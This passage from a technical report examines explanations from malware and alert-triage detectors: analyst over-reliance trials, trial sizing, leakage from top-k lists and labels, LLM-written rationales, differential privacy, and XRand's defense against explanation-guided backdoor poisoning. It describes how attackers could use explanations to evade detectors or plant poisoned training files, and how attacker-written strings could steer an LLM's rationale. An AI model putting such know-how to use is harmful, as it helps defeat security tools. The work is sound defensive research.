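The accuracy gap between the hybrid and the confidence bar is large and statistically significant. The gap between the hybrid and the counterfactual is small and not significant, at about 4 decisions out of 96 (24 people with four alerts each). The counterfactual style also required the most work, which a product maker would miss by looking only at accuracy.

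The study can't show what an explanation is worth because every participant always had one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were correct. The more persuasive styles may have helped people think, or may just have led them to follow a good recommendation more often. The "trust calibration" score doesn't settle this, since it comes from a questionnaire about trust and not from comparing trust with whether the recommendations were correct. Rajhans did notice that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

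*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. Its assistant learns which groups of features, such as packet counts or payload details, are worth looking at for a given network alert. Thirteen people classified four alerts with every feature on screen and four with only the groups the assistant suggested. Accuracy rose from 65.4% (34 of 52 answers) to 86.5% (45 of 52), and average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

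This study tested suggested context, not attributions, because participants had SHAP explanations in both conditions. Only one of the 13 had used an intrusion detection system, so the results may not generalize well to professionals, who already know where to look. The benefit also disappeared when participants could switch the other features back on. Accuracy returned to 65.4%, although everyone did that condition last and may have been tired. The most encouraging result was for the hardest alerts, which were harmless traffic that the underlying model misclassified as an attack. No participants classified these correctly with all the features, but 54% did with only the suggested ones.

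### When the explanation supports a wrong verdict

The best evidence from working analysts comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 external security analysts each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent with a short rationale, and knew roughly how accurate the agent was. A control group saw no AI output. A third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it.

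The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing a few verdicts and attaching rationales that plausibly fitted the emails. The table shows how often the analysts' own judgment matched the agent's verdict, which the control group never saw.

| Agent's verdict | Saw verdict and rationale | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
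| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent's verdict was "malicious", the verdict and rationale had no statistically significant effect on how often analysts confirmed real attacks or rejected false alarms. When the verdict was "not malicious", analysts with the agent cleared more of the harmless emails, but they also missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. Both of these differences are statistically significant.

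The agent's output made analysts more likely to clear whatever it had cleared, but no better at telling its correct clearances from its incorrect ones. The gap between the last two rows is 40 points with the agent and 48 without it.

Each queue held 19 harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared and one attack that it had wrongly cleared. With the agent's output, an analyst would raise about 4 fewer false alarms per queue (19 × 0.21) and miss 0.29 more attacks. The output therefore helps overall only if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. For a company facing a targeted intrusion, a missed attack seems far worse than that.

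Bono reports a much more favorable headline result, with analysts finding up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if they never look at the emails the agent cleared. He credits 83% of the gain to the shorter queue. The rest comes from seeing the agent's output, but the trial can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict. When analysts worked through the whole queue, their time per email didn't differ significantly from the control group's. The study is a vendor's evaluation of its own product, though it reports the unflattering timing result plainly.

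*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to the idea that over-reliance is mostly a problem of careless participants. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias (the tendency to lean too heavily on a machine's output) and four didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Three studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, but much more weakly. Bono's result is evidence against this idea. His participants were professionals judging real emails, with pay that depended partly on accuracy, and they still missed far more of the wrongly cleared attacks.

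It is more useful to distinguish explanations by how easily the reader can check them. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. An analyst can check "imports for writing into another process" by looking for the functions in the import table, but with "section entropy +0.17" the analyst can check only the number. This suggests that the plain-words list in the customer's row of the release table could be safer than the full vector, as well as less revealing, but these studies did not test that comparison.

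Asking analysts to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but Singh and colleagues note that such delays can lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. A maker therefore can't assume that an over-reliance rate measured elsewhere applies to its own product.

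### A minimal in-house trial

The maker can get its own baseline from a fairly simple experiment. The analyst sees the file's details, the verdict and the score in both conditions, and the top-5 list in only one. Keeping the verdict in both isolates the value of the explanation, which Bono's design couldn't do.

The maker can measure an explanation's value with 40 files whose true status it has established independently, divided into two similar sets of 20. Each analyst judges one set with the explanation and the other without it. A random draw decides which set gets the explanation and which condition comes first, so that neither easy files nor practice can favor one condition. At the two to three minutes per alert that ContextBuddy's participants needed, each analyst would take about two hours.

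Each set should include five files that the detector misclassifies. If the product explains only its alarms, these should be false alarms. If it also explains why it cleared a file, the maker should add missed malware and report the two kinds of error separately, since Bono found over-reliance on only one of them. The maker should use the product's real explanations for these files, because invented ones may be more or less convincing. The maker should also tell participants how accurate the detector is on the trial files.

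The trial will contain far more attacks than a normal day. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, so a realistic mix would need about 10,000 alerts to include one real attack. Analysts who expect attacks are probably more vigilant than usual, so the trial may understate over-reliance.

How many analysts does this take? For two independent groups of decisions with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is

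$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

decisions per condition. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an improvement from 70% to 80%, the maker needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 291 decisions per condition.

With 20 decisions per analyst in each condition, that would seem to require 15 analysts. But 20 answers from one analyst carry less information than answers from 20 analysts, since a skilled person will get most of them right. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05 (an assumed value that a pilot could replace), the total has to grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to 568 decisions, or 29 analysts. This figure is somewhat cautious because each analyst works in both conditions, so differences in skill partly cancel out.

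Many makers don't have 29 analysts to spare. By the same calculation, a trial with ten could reliably detect only a jump from 70% to about 86%. Recruiting analysts from customers may be better than filling the gap with students. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but it is still only a plan. A maker that mixes the two groups should report their results separately.

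Over-reliance is harder to measure than accuracy because only the files the detector got wrong can show it. With 29 analysts and five such files per condition, the trial could detect a rise in agreement with wrong verdicts from 17% to about 33%, but it would probably miss a smaller one. Detecting an effect as large as Bono's, from 17% to 46%, would take only 37 people per group with one wrong verdict each.

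The maker can subtract each analyst's accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it, and test whether those differences center on zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Singh and colleagues used, does this without assuming that the differences are normally distributed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instead uses McNemar's exact test, which counts the alerts that one approach gets right and the other gets wrong. That suits the AI agents in the study, since each can judge the same alert afresh, but a person would remember the alert. The maker should also record time, give the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each condition, and set its rules for excluding participants before the study starts. Bono removed 13 participants who had scored below 40%, which he says didn't change the results, but a maker that chose such a cutoff afterward could pick one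 that gave the result it wanted.

Once the maker has this baseline, it can repeat the trial with a reduced explanation in place of the full one. A small trial will produce a result of "no significant difference" even if the cut did real damage, so the maker has to be careful with that result. To show that a reduced version lowers accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points when accuracy is around 80%, it would need about 790 decisions per version, or 78 analysts after the same adjustment.

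## Showing less: top features, score bands and categories

The simplest way to protect an explanation is to release less of it. The maker starts with the full attribution vector and removes what each recipient can do without. This requires no change to the detector and works with every explanation method. The hard part is choosing what to remove so that the loss hinders attackers more than it hinders analysts.

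### Ways to cut an attribution vector

An obvious way to show less is to keonly the top k features. The maker can either rank features by the size of their attribution, whatever its sign, or list only those that support the verdict. Listing only supporting features can make the verdict look more certain than it is. In a made-up example, four features add +2.0 (entropy), +1.5 (suspicious imports), −1.8 (a valid signature) and −1.2 (a known publisher) to log-odds that start at 0. The total is 0.5, which is a score of 0.62, but the two features that support "malicious" would give 3.5 by themselves, which is a score of 0.97. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that picking features to fit the predicted class can have this effect. Ranking by size would put the valid signature second on the list, where the analyst would see it.

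Dropping the order hides which of the listed features mattered most, so the analyst loses a good place to start. Dropping the signs is worse because it hides whether each feature counted for or against the file. An analyst can guess that a valid signature counted in the file's favor, but "compile date" could have counted either way.

Rounding replaces "+0.17" with "strong" and a score of 0.96 with "high". This makes it harder for an attacker to derive his own explanations from scores, because small changes no longer show. If the "high" band runs from 0.90 to 1, he sees no difference when removing a feature lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.93. He still learns something whenever a change moves the score into another band, and four bands have three boundaries he can test, while a two-way verdict has only one. Very coarse bands may also mislead analysts. Rajhans warns that "high risk" and "low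 risk" labels made people accept or reject alerts too early, but the prototype in that study deliberately avoided such labels, so the experiment didn't test this.

Grouping adds up the attributions of related features. EMBER's eight feature groups are a ready-made choice for a malware scanner. Grouping can also correct the distortion that occurs when SHAP splits credit among redundant features. If four such features share a credit of 0.40, none of them may make the top-k list, but a group containing all four still gets 0.40. However, opposite effects within a group cancel out. If one import adds 0.12 and another subtracts 0.10, the import group gets only 0.02 and looks irrelevant. The maker can avoid this by reporting each group's evidence for and against the verdict separately.

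### How much information an answer can carry

To compare these cuts, the maker can count the possible answers. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. For an unordered list of 10 features out of 2,351, that is

$$\log_2\binom{2351}{10} \approx 90\ \text{bits}.$$

The table gives the same upper limit for other forms.

| Form of the answer | Bits per answer, at most | Bits in 1,000 answers, at most |
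|---|---|---|
| Full vector, 16 bits per number | 37,616 | 37.6 million |
| Full vector, five bands per feature | 5,459 | 5.5 million |
| Top 10 with 16-bit numbers | 250 | 250,000 |
| Top 10 in order, with signs | 122 | 122,000 |
| Top 10 in order, no signs | 112 | 112,000 |
| Top 10, no order or signs | 90 | 90,000 |
| Top 5, no order or signs | 49 | 49,000 |
| One of 12 categories | 3.6 | 3,600 |
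| Verdict | 1 | 1,000 |

Most of the reduction comes from leaving features out. Dropping the order of a top-10 list removes only 22 bits and dropping the signs removes 10, so neither is worth dropping if the analyst needs it. Category labels lose their advantage if the product can attach several at once. The successor to EMBER has 118 behavior tags, and a product that could attach any combination of them could reveal up to 118 bits per file, more than an unordered top-10 list.

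The limits add up over many queries, even if the attacker chooses each file after seeing the previous answer. A thousand unordered top-10 lists can carry as much information as 2.4 full vectors, while a thousand category labels carry less than a tenth of the information in one full vector.

These figures are capacities rather than measured leakage, and real answers carry less because an attacker can partly predict them. If nine out of ten alerts get the same category and the rest are spread evenly over the other eleven, a label carries 0.8 bits on average instead of 3.6. Similar files also produce similar lists, so the thousandth answer usually adds much less than the first.

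An explanation's capacity gives the minimum number of answers an attack needs, but it can't show that the explanation is safe. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of a linear detector's 2,351 weights needs 37,616 bits to recover them all at 16 bits each. That takes at least 418 unordered top-10 lists or roughly 10,500 category labels, if the attacker sees nothing else. But an approximate copy takes fewer bits, and an evasion attempt may need only the name of one feature.

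Oksuz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the attack studies. They argue that extra detail increases the risk when it preserves information that a particular attack needs, so richer explanations don't always leak more. In one extraction attack, for example, processed gradients worked less well than raw ones on harder data. They still recommend that evaluations report how many values each answer contains, how precise they are, and how many alternative explanations the service returns.

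### What a short list gives away

A top-k list removes most of the vector but keeps the part that someone trying to evade the detector wants most. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) show in *PROVEX* that this person may need very little information. They added explanations to KAIROS, an intrusion detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph of programs, files and network connections linked by events. In a recorded attack, a web server started a command shell, which then used a file in a temporary folder and connected to an outside address.

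Dhanuka and Rastogi removed single edges from the graph and ran the detector again. Without the top-ranked edge, from the web server to the shell, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Removing the second or the third edge also cancelled the alert, while removing either of two low-ranked edges changed the score by only 3% and 1%. This supports the explanation's fidelity, but even a top-1 list would have included an event whose absence stops the alert. An attacker can't always use this, because deleting an edge from a graph is much easier than carrying out the attack without starting a shell.

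Short lists of top features can help other attacks too. Oksuz and colleagues note that attackers trying to copy a model can use feature importance to choose which features to change in their next query, and the top few are the natural ones to try. The list also keeps the important features, which inversion attacks recover best, but removing the numbers takes away the input those attacks were designed to use.

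Readers can also use the numbers to put limits on the attributions of features that aren't on the list. If a top-5 list ranks features by absolute value and ends at +0.04, every unlisted attribution must lie between −0.04 and +0.04.

The cutoff creates an opening for manipulation as well. When the fifth feature has an attribution of +0.040 and the sixth has +0.039, a tiny change to the file can push an incriminating line off the list. An analyst would see the change in a full vector as negligible, but in the short list a piece of evidence has vanished. (Randomly swapping top features, which the next section covers, makes the list less predictable for attackers but also less accurate.)

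### Behavior and attack-technique labels

Makers who want to release categories can take them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior in which "tactics" are an attacker's goals and "techniques" are ways of reaching them. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined how three commercial products attach these labels to their detection rules. The version they used has 14 tactics and 191 techniques, so a tactic label can carry at most 3.8 bits of information and a technique label at most 7.6.

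A category that is too broad to act on protects the detector but makes the explanation almost worthless. For example, one of the rules detects someone using a Windows utility to clear the computer's event logs. Its technique is "Indicator Removal", which belongs to the tactic "Defense Evasion". That tactic covers 42 techniques, so an analyst who sees only the tactic knows that somebody may be hiding something, but not whether to look for deleted logs or a disguised program. The technique narrows the search to deleted traces, and the rule itself specifies the utility.

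MITRE's product evaluations use a similar scale. According to *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), in the 2022 round MITRE graded detections as None, Telemetry, General, Tactic or Technique, and recorded only the detection with the most context for each attack step. A maker could use these grades to set how much an explanation reveals, choosing the lowest grade that still lets the recipient do their job.

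A label can also reveal more than its capacity suggests. In the three products, about 10% to 13% of techniques had only one rule each, so the label for any of those techniques identifies the rule that fired. Two of the three rule sets are public, so an attacker could look up the rule's conditions. Carbon Black, by contrast, had 142 rules for a single technique, and that label reveals almost nothing about which one fired. Before releasing labels, a maker should count how many distinct causes each one covers and merge those that cover few.

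Labels can be wrong about the detector's reason, too. Virkud and colleagues compared 37 threats named in the rules of at least two products. They found the products' labels were equally valid but inconsistent, so an analyst could reach a different conclusion about the same threat depending on the product.

The problem is bigger for a machine-learning detector, since it has no labeled rules. The maker has to translate features into labels or train a second model to do it. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out that the evidence is often ambiguous, because closely related techniques tend to use the same low-level operations and one technique can serve several tactics.

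Suppose the detector flags a packed file because of its entropy and missing signature, and a second model labels it "process injection" because of a few imports. The analyst looks for injected code, finds none and dismisses the alert, although the detector's reasons are still valid. The maker can catch many of these mismatches by removing the features behind the label and checking that the detector's score drops. When no category accounts for much of the score, the product should show "no clear category" instead of the nearest one.

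### Short written rationales

The shortest kind of rationale is a few words next to each piece of evidence. Dhanuka and Rastogi label the three main edges of the attack "Execution", "Persistence" and "Exfiltration". They also sketch one-line reasons, such as that a web server started a shell, which was rare, new to the detector and critical to the alert. These lines seem easy to act on, since the analyst can check whether the web server did start a shell.

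But the evidence for their usefulness is qualitative. Dhanuka and Rastogi relied on "feedback from peers and our own analysis" of one attack, didn't measure accuracy or time, and hadn't finished building the analyst dashboard. They also found that the explanations could justify false alarms, because a rare but harmless maintenance task really was unusual by the detector's measure. When importance was spread over many edges, they suggested showing only the top two for clarity, which would make a complicated decision look simple.

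Large language models can turn attributions into longer prose. Ndichu and colleagues say that explanations that don't map onto security concepts are a persistent barrier to adoption, and they see language models as a natural way to make that connection. They cite a system called PAIEL, which gives a language model details of the network protocol and other context. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and actionable than the baseline output. This is encouraging, but the analysts were judging the text, which doesn't show whether it improved their decisions.

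The main danger is an explanation that reads well but has little to do with the score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which gives language models the top three SHAP features of each case, notes that language models may flip the sign of a counterintuitive attribution or change a feature's value to a more expected one. They can also add features that the model being explained never used. A malware rationale could fail in the same way. If a digital signature counted against a file because malware in the training data often carried stolen ones, a language model might well describe the signature as reassuring.

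A maker can check for some of these errors automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, then compares them with the original SHAP table and reports every mismatch. Simple rules can turn the mismatches into corrections, without another language model. This check would catch the flipped signature but not an error in the SHAP table itself. The extraction step can also make mistakes, so the maker should check a sample by hand.

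Some triage tools get both the verdict and the reason from a language model, so there may be no attribution table to check the reason against. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the usual tests of such explanations show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the stated reason matches the computation inside the model. A maker should present these reasons as suggestions to check, not as a record of why the tool reached its verdict.

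Written rationales are also hard to limit. At 8 bits per character, a 300-character text could carry up to 2,400 bits, nearly ten times as much as a top-10 list with numbers. But the text can only reveal information about the detector that the language model has. If the model receives only the category label and facts the recipient already has, and has no other information about the detector, the rationale reveals no more about the detector than the label does. Giving the model the full vector and telling it to keep most of the vector secret is much riskier, because the protection depends on the model following instructions.

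*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a language-model assistant in a working security operations center, where analysts wrote their own versions of its instructions and switched between them. They differed in how much raw log data and how many ruled-out indicators they included in their write-ups, so a fixed format would have annoyed some of them. A product can allow this customization without exposing protected details if the maker removes those details before passing the data to the model. Strings from the submitted file also need care, because an attacker may have written them to influence the model's rationale.

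### How much detail analysts need

The experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest to a security study of how many features to show. Novices did better with selected groups of features than with all of them, but trust in the explanations didn't rise, with average ratings of 4.95 for the selection and 5.23 for all features. The experiment changed more than the length of the list, because each set of features had its own classifier, which the explanations were based on. A maker who shortens the list still has a detector that uses all 2,351 features, so the verdict may depend on evidence the analyst can't see.

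For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 24. During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary, indicators such as a known malicious domain, and next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores. A confidence figure alone wasn't enough for them, and they also wanted context such as similar past incidents or the importance of the affected machine.

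These preferences support giving most customers a few plain lines instead of a vector, but they don't show that the shorter version leads to better decisions. Rastogi and colleagues draw a curve in which trust is highest at a moderate level of detail, but they built it by rating interview statements for trust and complexity, not by testing analysts at different levels of detail. They also report that participants would accept less accurate AI if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence, so an explanation that people like can also lead them to trust wrong results.

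Removing too much from an explanation can leave an analyst with feature names but no idea what they mean. Bhusal and colleagues showed top-10 feature lists for PDF malware to an expert with more than ten years of experience. The expert was interested in a feature of the author field, which they hadn't considered a sign of malware, but wanted real examples and a verbal explanation of why it ranked so high. Adding one sentence about what a feature means may help more than listing five more features, and it needn't reveal more about the file's score.

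Needs also vary by role. Rastogi and colleagues propose short summaries for the analysts who first sort alerts and feature attributions for those who investigate further. Rajhans similarly recommends showing a little at first and letting the reader open more. This reduces clutter, but it reduces leakage only if some accounts can't open the extra detail, since an attacker with a customer account will open everything they can.

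Evidence from other expert work is limited. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings chose how detailed they wanted explanations to be. Six chose medium, two chose detailed and nobody chose brief. *How good is my story?* (2024) cites a pilot study in which participants preferred written narratives to SHAP plots. Both results are about preferences, and people who mark sleep recordings don't face an adversary who reads the same explanations.

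None of these studies gave security analysts the same detector's explanation at several lengths and measured their decisions. They therefore offer no good basis for choosing five features over three or ten, or for estimating how much accuracy analysts lose with a category label. A maker has to run its own trial to find out, and should start by comparing forms that differ a lot, such as a top-5 list and a category label. Adding or removing one feature probably has too small an effect to detect with the number of analysts most makers can recruit.

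## Adding noise with a differential privacy guarantee

A shorter explanation is still exact about whatever it includes, so the maker can also add random noise to what it releases. Differential privacy is a way to choose that noise so that there is a provable limit on how much the probabilities of the output can change when the protected data change, which limits what anyone can learn about those data. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the method and its settings. But it covers only the data specified in the guarantee, so the maker has to check exactly what each mechanism protects.

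### What the guarantee protects

In central differential privacy, the maker holds a dataset and adds noise to the answers it computes from that dataset. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, write the guarantee for a whole series of k explanations:

$$\Pr[\phi_1 \in S_1, \dots, \phi_k \in S_k] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\phi'_1 \in S_1, \dots, \phi'_k \in S_k] + \delta$$

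The explanations φ come from the full dataset, the explanations φ′ come from the same dataset with one record left out, and the S's are any sets of possible outputs. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. The tiny allowance for rare failures is δ, such as one in a million. Ignoring δ, someone who sees the explanations can revise the odds that a given record was in the dataset by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10.

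In local differential privacy, each item gets its noise before anyone outside sees it:

$$\Pr[A(x) = o] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(x') = o]$$

Here A is the randomized procedure, o is any possible output, and x and x′ are any two inputs, however different, which makes this guarantee much more demanding. The classic example is a yes-or-no answer such as "Is this file packed?" With ε = 1, the product gives the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time, because 73/27 is about e.

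Explanation tools add noise in at least four places, with different results.

| Where the noise goes | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| Each file's attributions (local) | The exact attributions of that file | The verdict, and patterns that emerge over many files |
| The fitting of an explanation to stored files (central) | Whether one stored file was used | The detector, and the file the customer submitted |
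| The detector's overall ranking of features (local) | Which features rank highest | The exact attributions of most features |
| The detector's training (central) | Whether one file was in the training data | The detector, and the file the customer submitted |

Central guarantees also depend on what counts as one record. If a company's 50 builds of the same program are all in the training data, a guarantee of ε = 1 per file is only ε = 50 for the program. A maker that wants to protect customers rather than files has to calibrate the noise to everything one customer contributed.

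### How much noise ten attributions need

Suppose a product releases attributions for the same ten features of every file and is meant to provide local differential privacy. It first clips each attribution to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, because no finite amount of noise would be enough if the values had no limit. Each attribution can then differ by at most 1 between two files, so the ten differences add up to at most 10, and this maximum total is the sensitivity.

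Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is its scale. When the true values shift by a total of 10, the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^(10/b). Setting this equal to e^ε gives

$$b = \frac{10}{\varepsilon}.$$

The flagged file from the first section had an attribution of +0.17 for section entropy. The table shows how the noise changes that number.

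| ε | Noise scale | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that +0.17 stays positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 50.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.41 | 57.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 98.3% |

At ε = 1, the noise makes the sign in the explanation practically random. The explanation becomes readable at an ε of about 100, where the guarantee allows odds to change by a 44-digit factor and so offers no protection. No setting in between gives both a useful number to the analyst and a meaningful guarantee to the maker.

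Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the product always explains the same ten features. If it picks the ten strongest features of each file, their names also leak information, which the noise added to the numbers doesn't protect. Releasing all 2,351 attributions would raise the sensitivity to 2,351.

Averages need far less noise. Suppose the maker publishes the mean attributions over 10,000 files and wants central protection for each file. Replacing one file changes the ten means by at most 10/10,000 = 0.001 in total, so at ε = 1 the noise scale is only 0.001. Publishing noisy averages is a good way to show what a detector generally relies on, but it doesn't help explain a single alert. *HXAI* (2026) found a similar contrast with data on energy use. At ε of about 1.05, SHAP explanations with local noise had flipped signs and an unstable order, while explanations for a whole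 zone still showed the dominant features.

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used ε = 1 for noise on individual explanations, after finding that smaller values made no substantial difference to privacy. In the ten-feature example, noise at ε = 1 already hides the attributions, so a smaller ε would make little difference there either. A maker therefore can't conclude from the paper's finding that ε hardly matters.

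### When someone asks again

If each answer has a privacy budget of ε and an attacker collects k answers about the same protected data, the combined budget is kε. A thousand answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined budget of 100. When ε is small, a tighter bound grows more slowly with k but adds a small δ to the guarantee. For the same thousand answers and an added δ of one in a million, it gives about 27, which is still too large to guarantee much privacy.

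The privacy budgets of repeated requests must be added up because an attacker can average out the noise. If the product draws fresh Laplace noise each time someone requests the same explanation, the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of requests. At ε = 10, 800 requests reduce it from 1.41 to 0.05, which is enough to read the entropy attribution. At ε = 1, reaching 0.05 takes 80,000 requests, which use a total budget of 80,000 even if the maker advertises "ε = 1".

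The maker can stop this by drawing the noise once for each file and returning the same noisy explanation every time. Repeated queries then reveal no more than the first answer, and the budget for that file stays at ε. The analyst also benefits because the explanation no longer changes when they reopen the alert.

The product could store the noisy answer, or generate the noise from a secret key and the file's features. Both options fail if the attacker can get fresh noise by changing an irrelevant byte. Generating the noise from the features the detector uses, instead of from the file's fingerprint, prevents the easiest form of this attack. But an attacker can also change a feature slightly, and a group of near-identical files reveals almost as much as repeated requests for one file. The maker therefore has to count such files against a shared privacy budget.

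If an update changes the detector but the noise stays the same, subtracting the old explanation from the new one cancels the noise and gives the exact change in the attributions. The maker should therefore draw new noise for each version and count each version's explanations against the privacy budget.

*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) clips SHAP values from a tree model and adds Laplace noise at ε = 1.2. It adds the noise once for each participating client after training, so it needs no privacy accounting across training rounds. It also uses a fixed random seed so that others can reproduce the results. That is sensible in research, but anyone who knows a product's seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

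### Private explanations from stored files

Many explanation methods compare the submitted file with a stock of other files, and a maker might want to use confidential customer files for this. Patel and colleagues protect this kind of stock, which they call the explanation dataset. Their method fits a simple linear model around the submitted input, much as LIME does, but uses stored records instead of artificial variants. It improves the fit in small steps and adds Gaussian noise (noise that follows a bell curve) to each step.

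The noise can be small because one record has little influence among many. The method has to ensure this by limiting the weight of records according to their distance from the input. With n features and m stored records, the bound on the extra error is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{n \log m}}{m\,\varepsilon}.$$

The error bound gets tighter with more stored records and looser with more features. In a test on 8.8 million film reviews with 500 possible words, each explanation had a privacy budget (ε) of about 0.1, and on average 3.9 of its top five words matched LIME's. EMBER has 2,351 features and 600,000 labeled training files, which makes the bound about 30 times looser than for the reviews at the same ε. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, but a product maker can't assume that the result for reviews carries over to malware.

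Patel and colleagues also save privacy budget by reusing old answers. If a new input is very close to one already explained, the system returns the earlier explanation without using any of the budget. Otherwise, it can start the fitting process from the most suitable earlier explanation and stop sooner. In their tests, about the first 100 queries used most of the budget. After the budget runs out, the system can still explain new inputs using the answers it has already released. These later explanations fit less well, but they reveal nothing new about the stored files.

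This reuse needs care when a scanner has many customers. The guarantee protects the stored files but not the queries, so a customer who receives an explanation first made for someone else may learn that another customer submitted a similar file. Keeping a separate history for each customer avoids this but reduces the savings.

### XRand and the backdoor attack

The best-known defense of this kind for malware detectors responds to the backdoor attack in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The attacker contributes files to the crowdsourced feeds that vendors use for training, but doesn't control how the vendor labels them. The attacker needs to know which features and values the detector treats as strong signs of harmless software, and can find the features by adding up SHAP values over many files. If enough planted files share a pattern of such features,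 the next version of the detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless software and lets through malware that contains it. The study also tested defenses and found the attack difficult to stop completely.

*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, XRand, meant to withhold the information that this attack needs. The assumed setting is a cloud service that returns a verdict and a full SHAP vector for every file, and that trains on its own data plus files from users. XRand works in two steps.

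**Swapping features in the overall ranking.** XRand adds up the SHAP values over the service's own data and ranks the features by how strongly they point to harmless software. Each of the top k features either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next τ features:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + \tau - 1}, \qquad q_{i,j} = \frac{\tau - 1}{e^{\beta} + \tau - 1}\,q_j$$

Here p is the probability that feature i stays, and the other formula gives the probability that it swaps with feature j. The weights q_j sum to 1 and are larger for swaps that reduce the explanation's fit less. XRand measures fit by how much a linear model with the swapped values differs from the detector on nearby inputs. β controls how often features stay.

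Theorem 1 shows how large β may be if feature i has a budget of ε_i. The most likely outcome for a feature is to stay, and the least likely is a swap with the lowest weight, q_min. The guarantee requires the ratio of these two probabilities to be at most e^(ε_i), so

$$\beta \le \varepsilon_i + \ln(\tau - 1) + \ln q_{\min}.$$

The total budget ε is the sum over the k features. If all swap weights are equal, q_min is 1/τ, and the chance of staying becomes

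$$p_i = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_i}}{e^{\varepsilon_i} + \tau}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues use τ = 50. With k = 10 and a total ε of 1, each feature's budget is 0.1 and its chance of staying is 1.105/51.105, or 2.2%. With a total ε of 10, each feature's budget is 1 and its chance of staying is 2.718/52.718, or 5.2%. Unequal weights make these chances smaller, because q_min is then below 1/50.

A random choice among 51 features would keep the original one 2.0% of the time, so at ε = 1 XRand's choice is almost completely random. Even at ε = 10, it keeps only about one of the ten features in every two draws of the ranking. The total ε would have to be about 39 for a feature to have an even chance of staying. XRand can protect well at a budget that is normally considered weak because it divides that budget among ten choices.

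The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do when two features draw the same partner. With ten features and 50 equally likely partners, at least two features would share a partner about 60% of the time. Drawing again would make the choices depend on each other, but the proof adds up the budgets on the assumption that the choices are independent.

**Adjusting each explanation.** For each submitted file, XRand computes the real SHAP vector w_x and looks for the adjustment φ that solves

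$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{z \in N(x)} \bigl((w_x + \phi)^{\top} z - f(z)\bigr)^2 e^{-\|z - x\|^2/\sigma^2} + \lambda\|\phi\|$$

while putting the swapped features in their new order. The first part keeps the explanation close to the detector f on a set N(x) of inputs near the file, with more weight on the closest ones. The second part discourages large adjustments. All features outside the swaps and their immediate neighbors keep their exact values. Since every file's explanation follows the same new order, the attacker gets the same order when adding them up. XRand draws the swaps only once, so averaging can't remove them.

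But Theorem 1 covers only the random ranking. The second step uses the file's real SHAP values, so ε doesn't limit what the finished explanation reveals. About 2,290 of its 2,351 numbers are exact. If a file's real values violate the new order, the smallest adjustment tends to stop as soon as two features have equal values, and an adaptive attacker could look for such ties as possible signs of the adjustment.

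### What the XRand tests found

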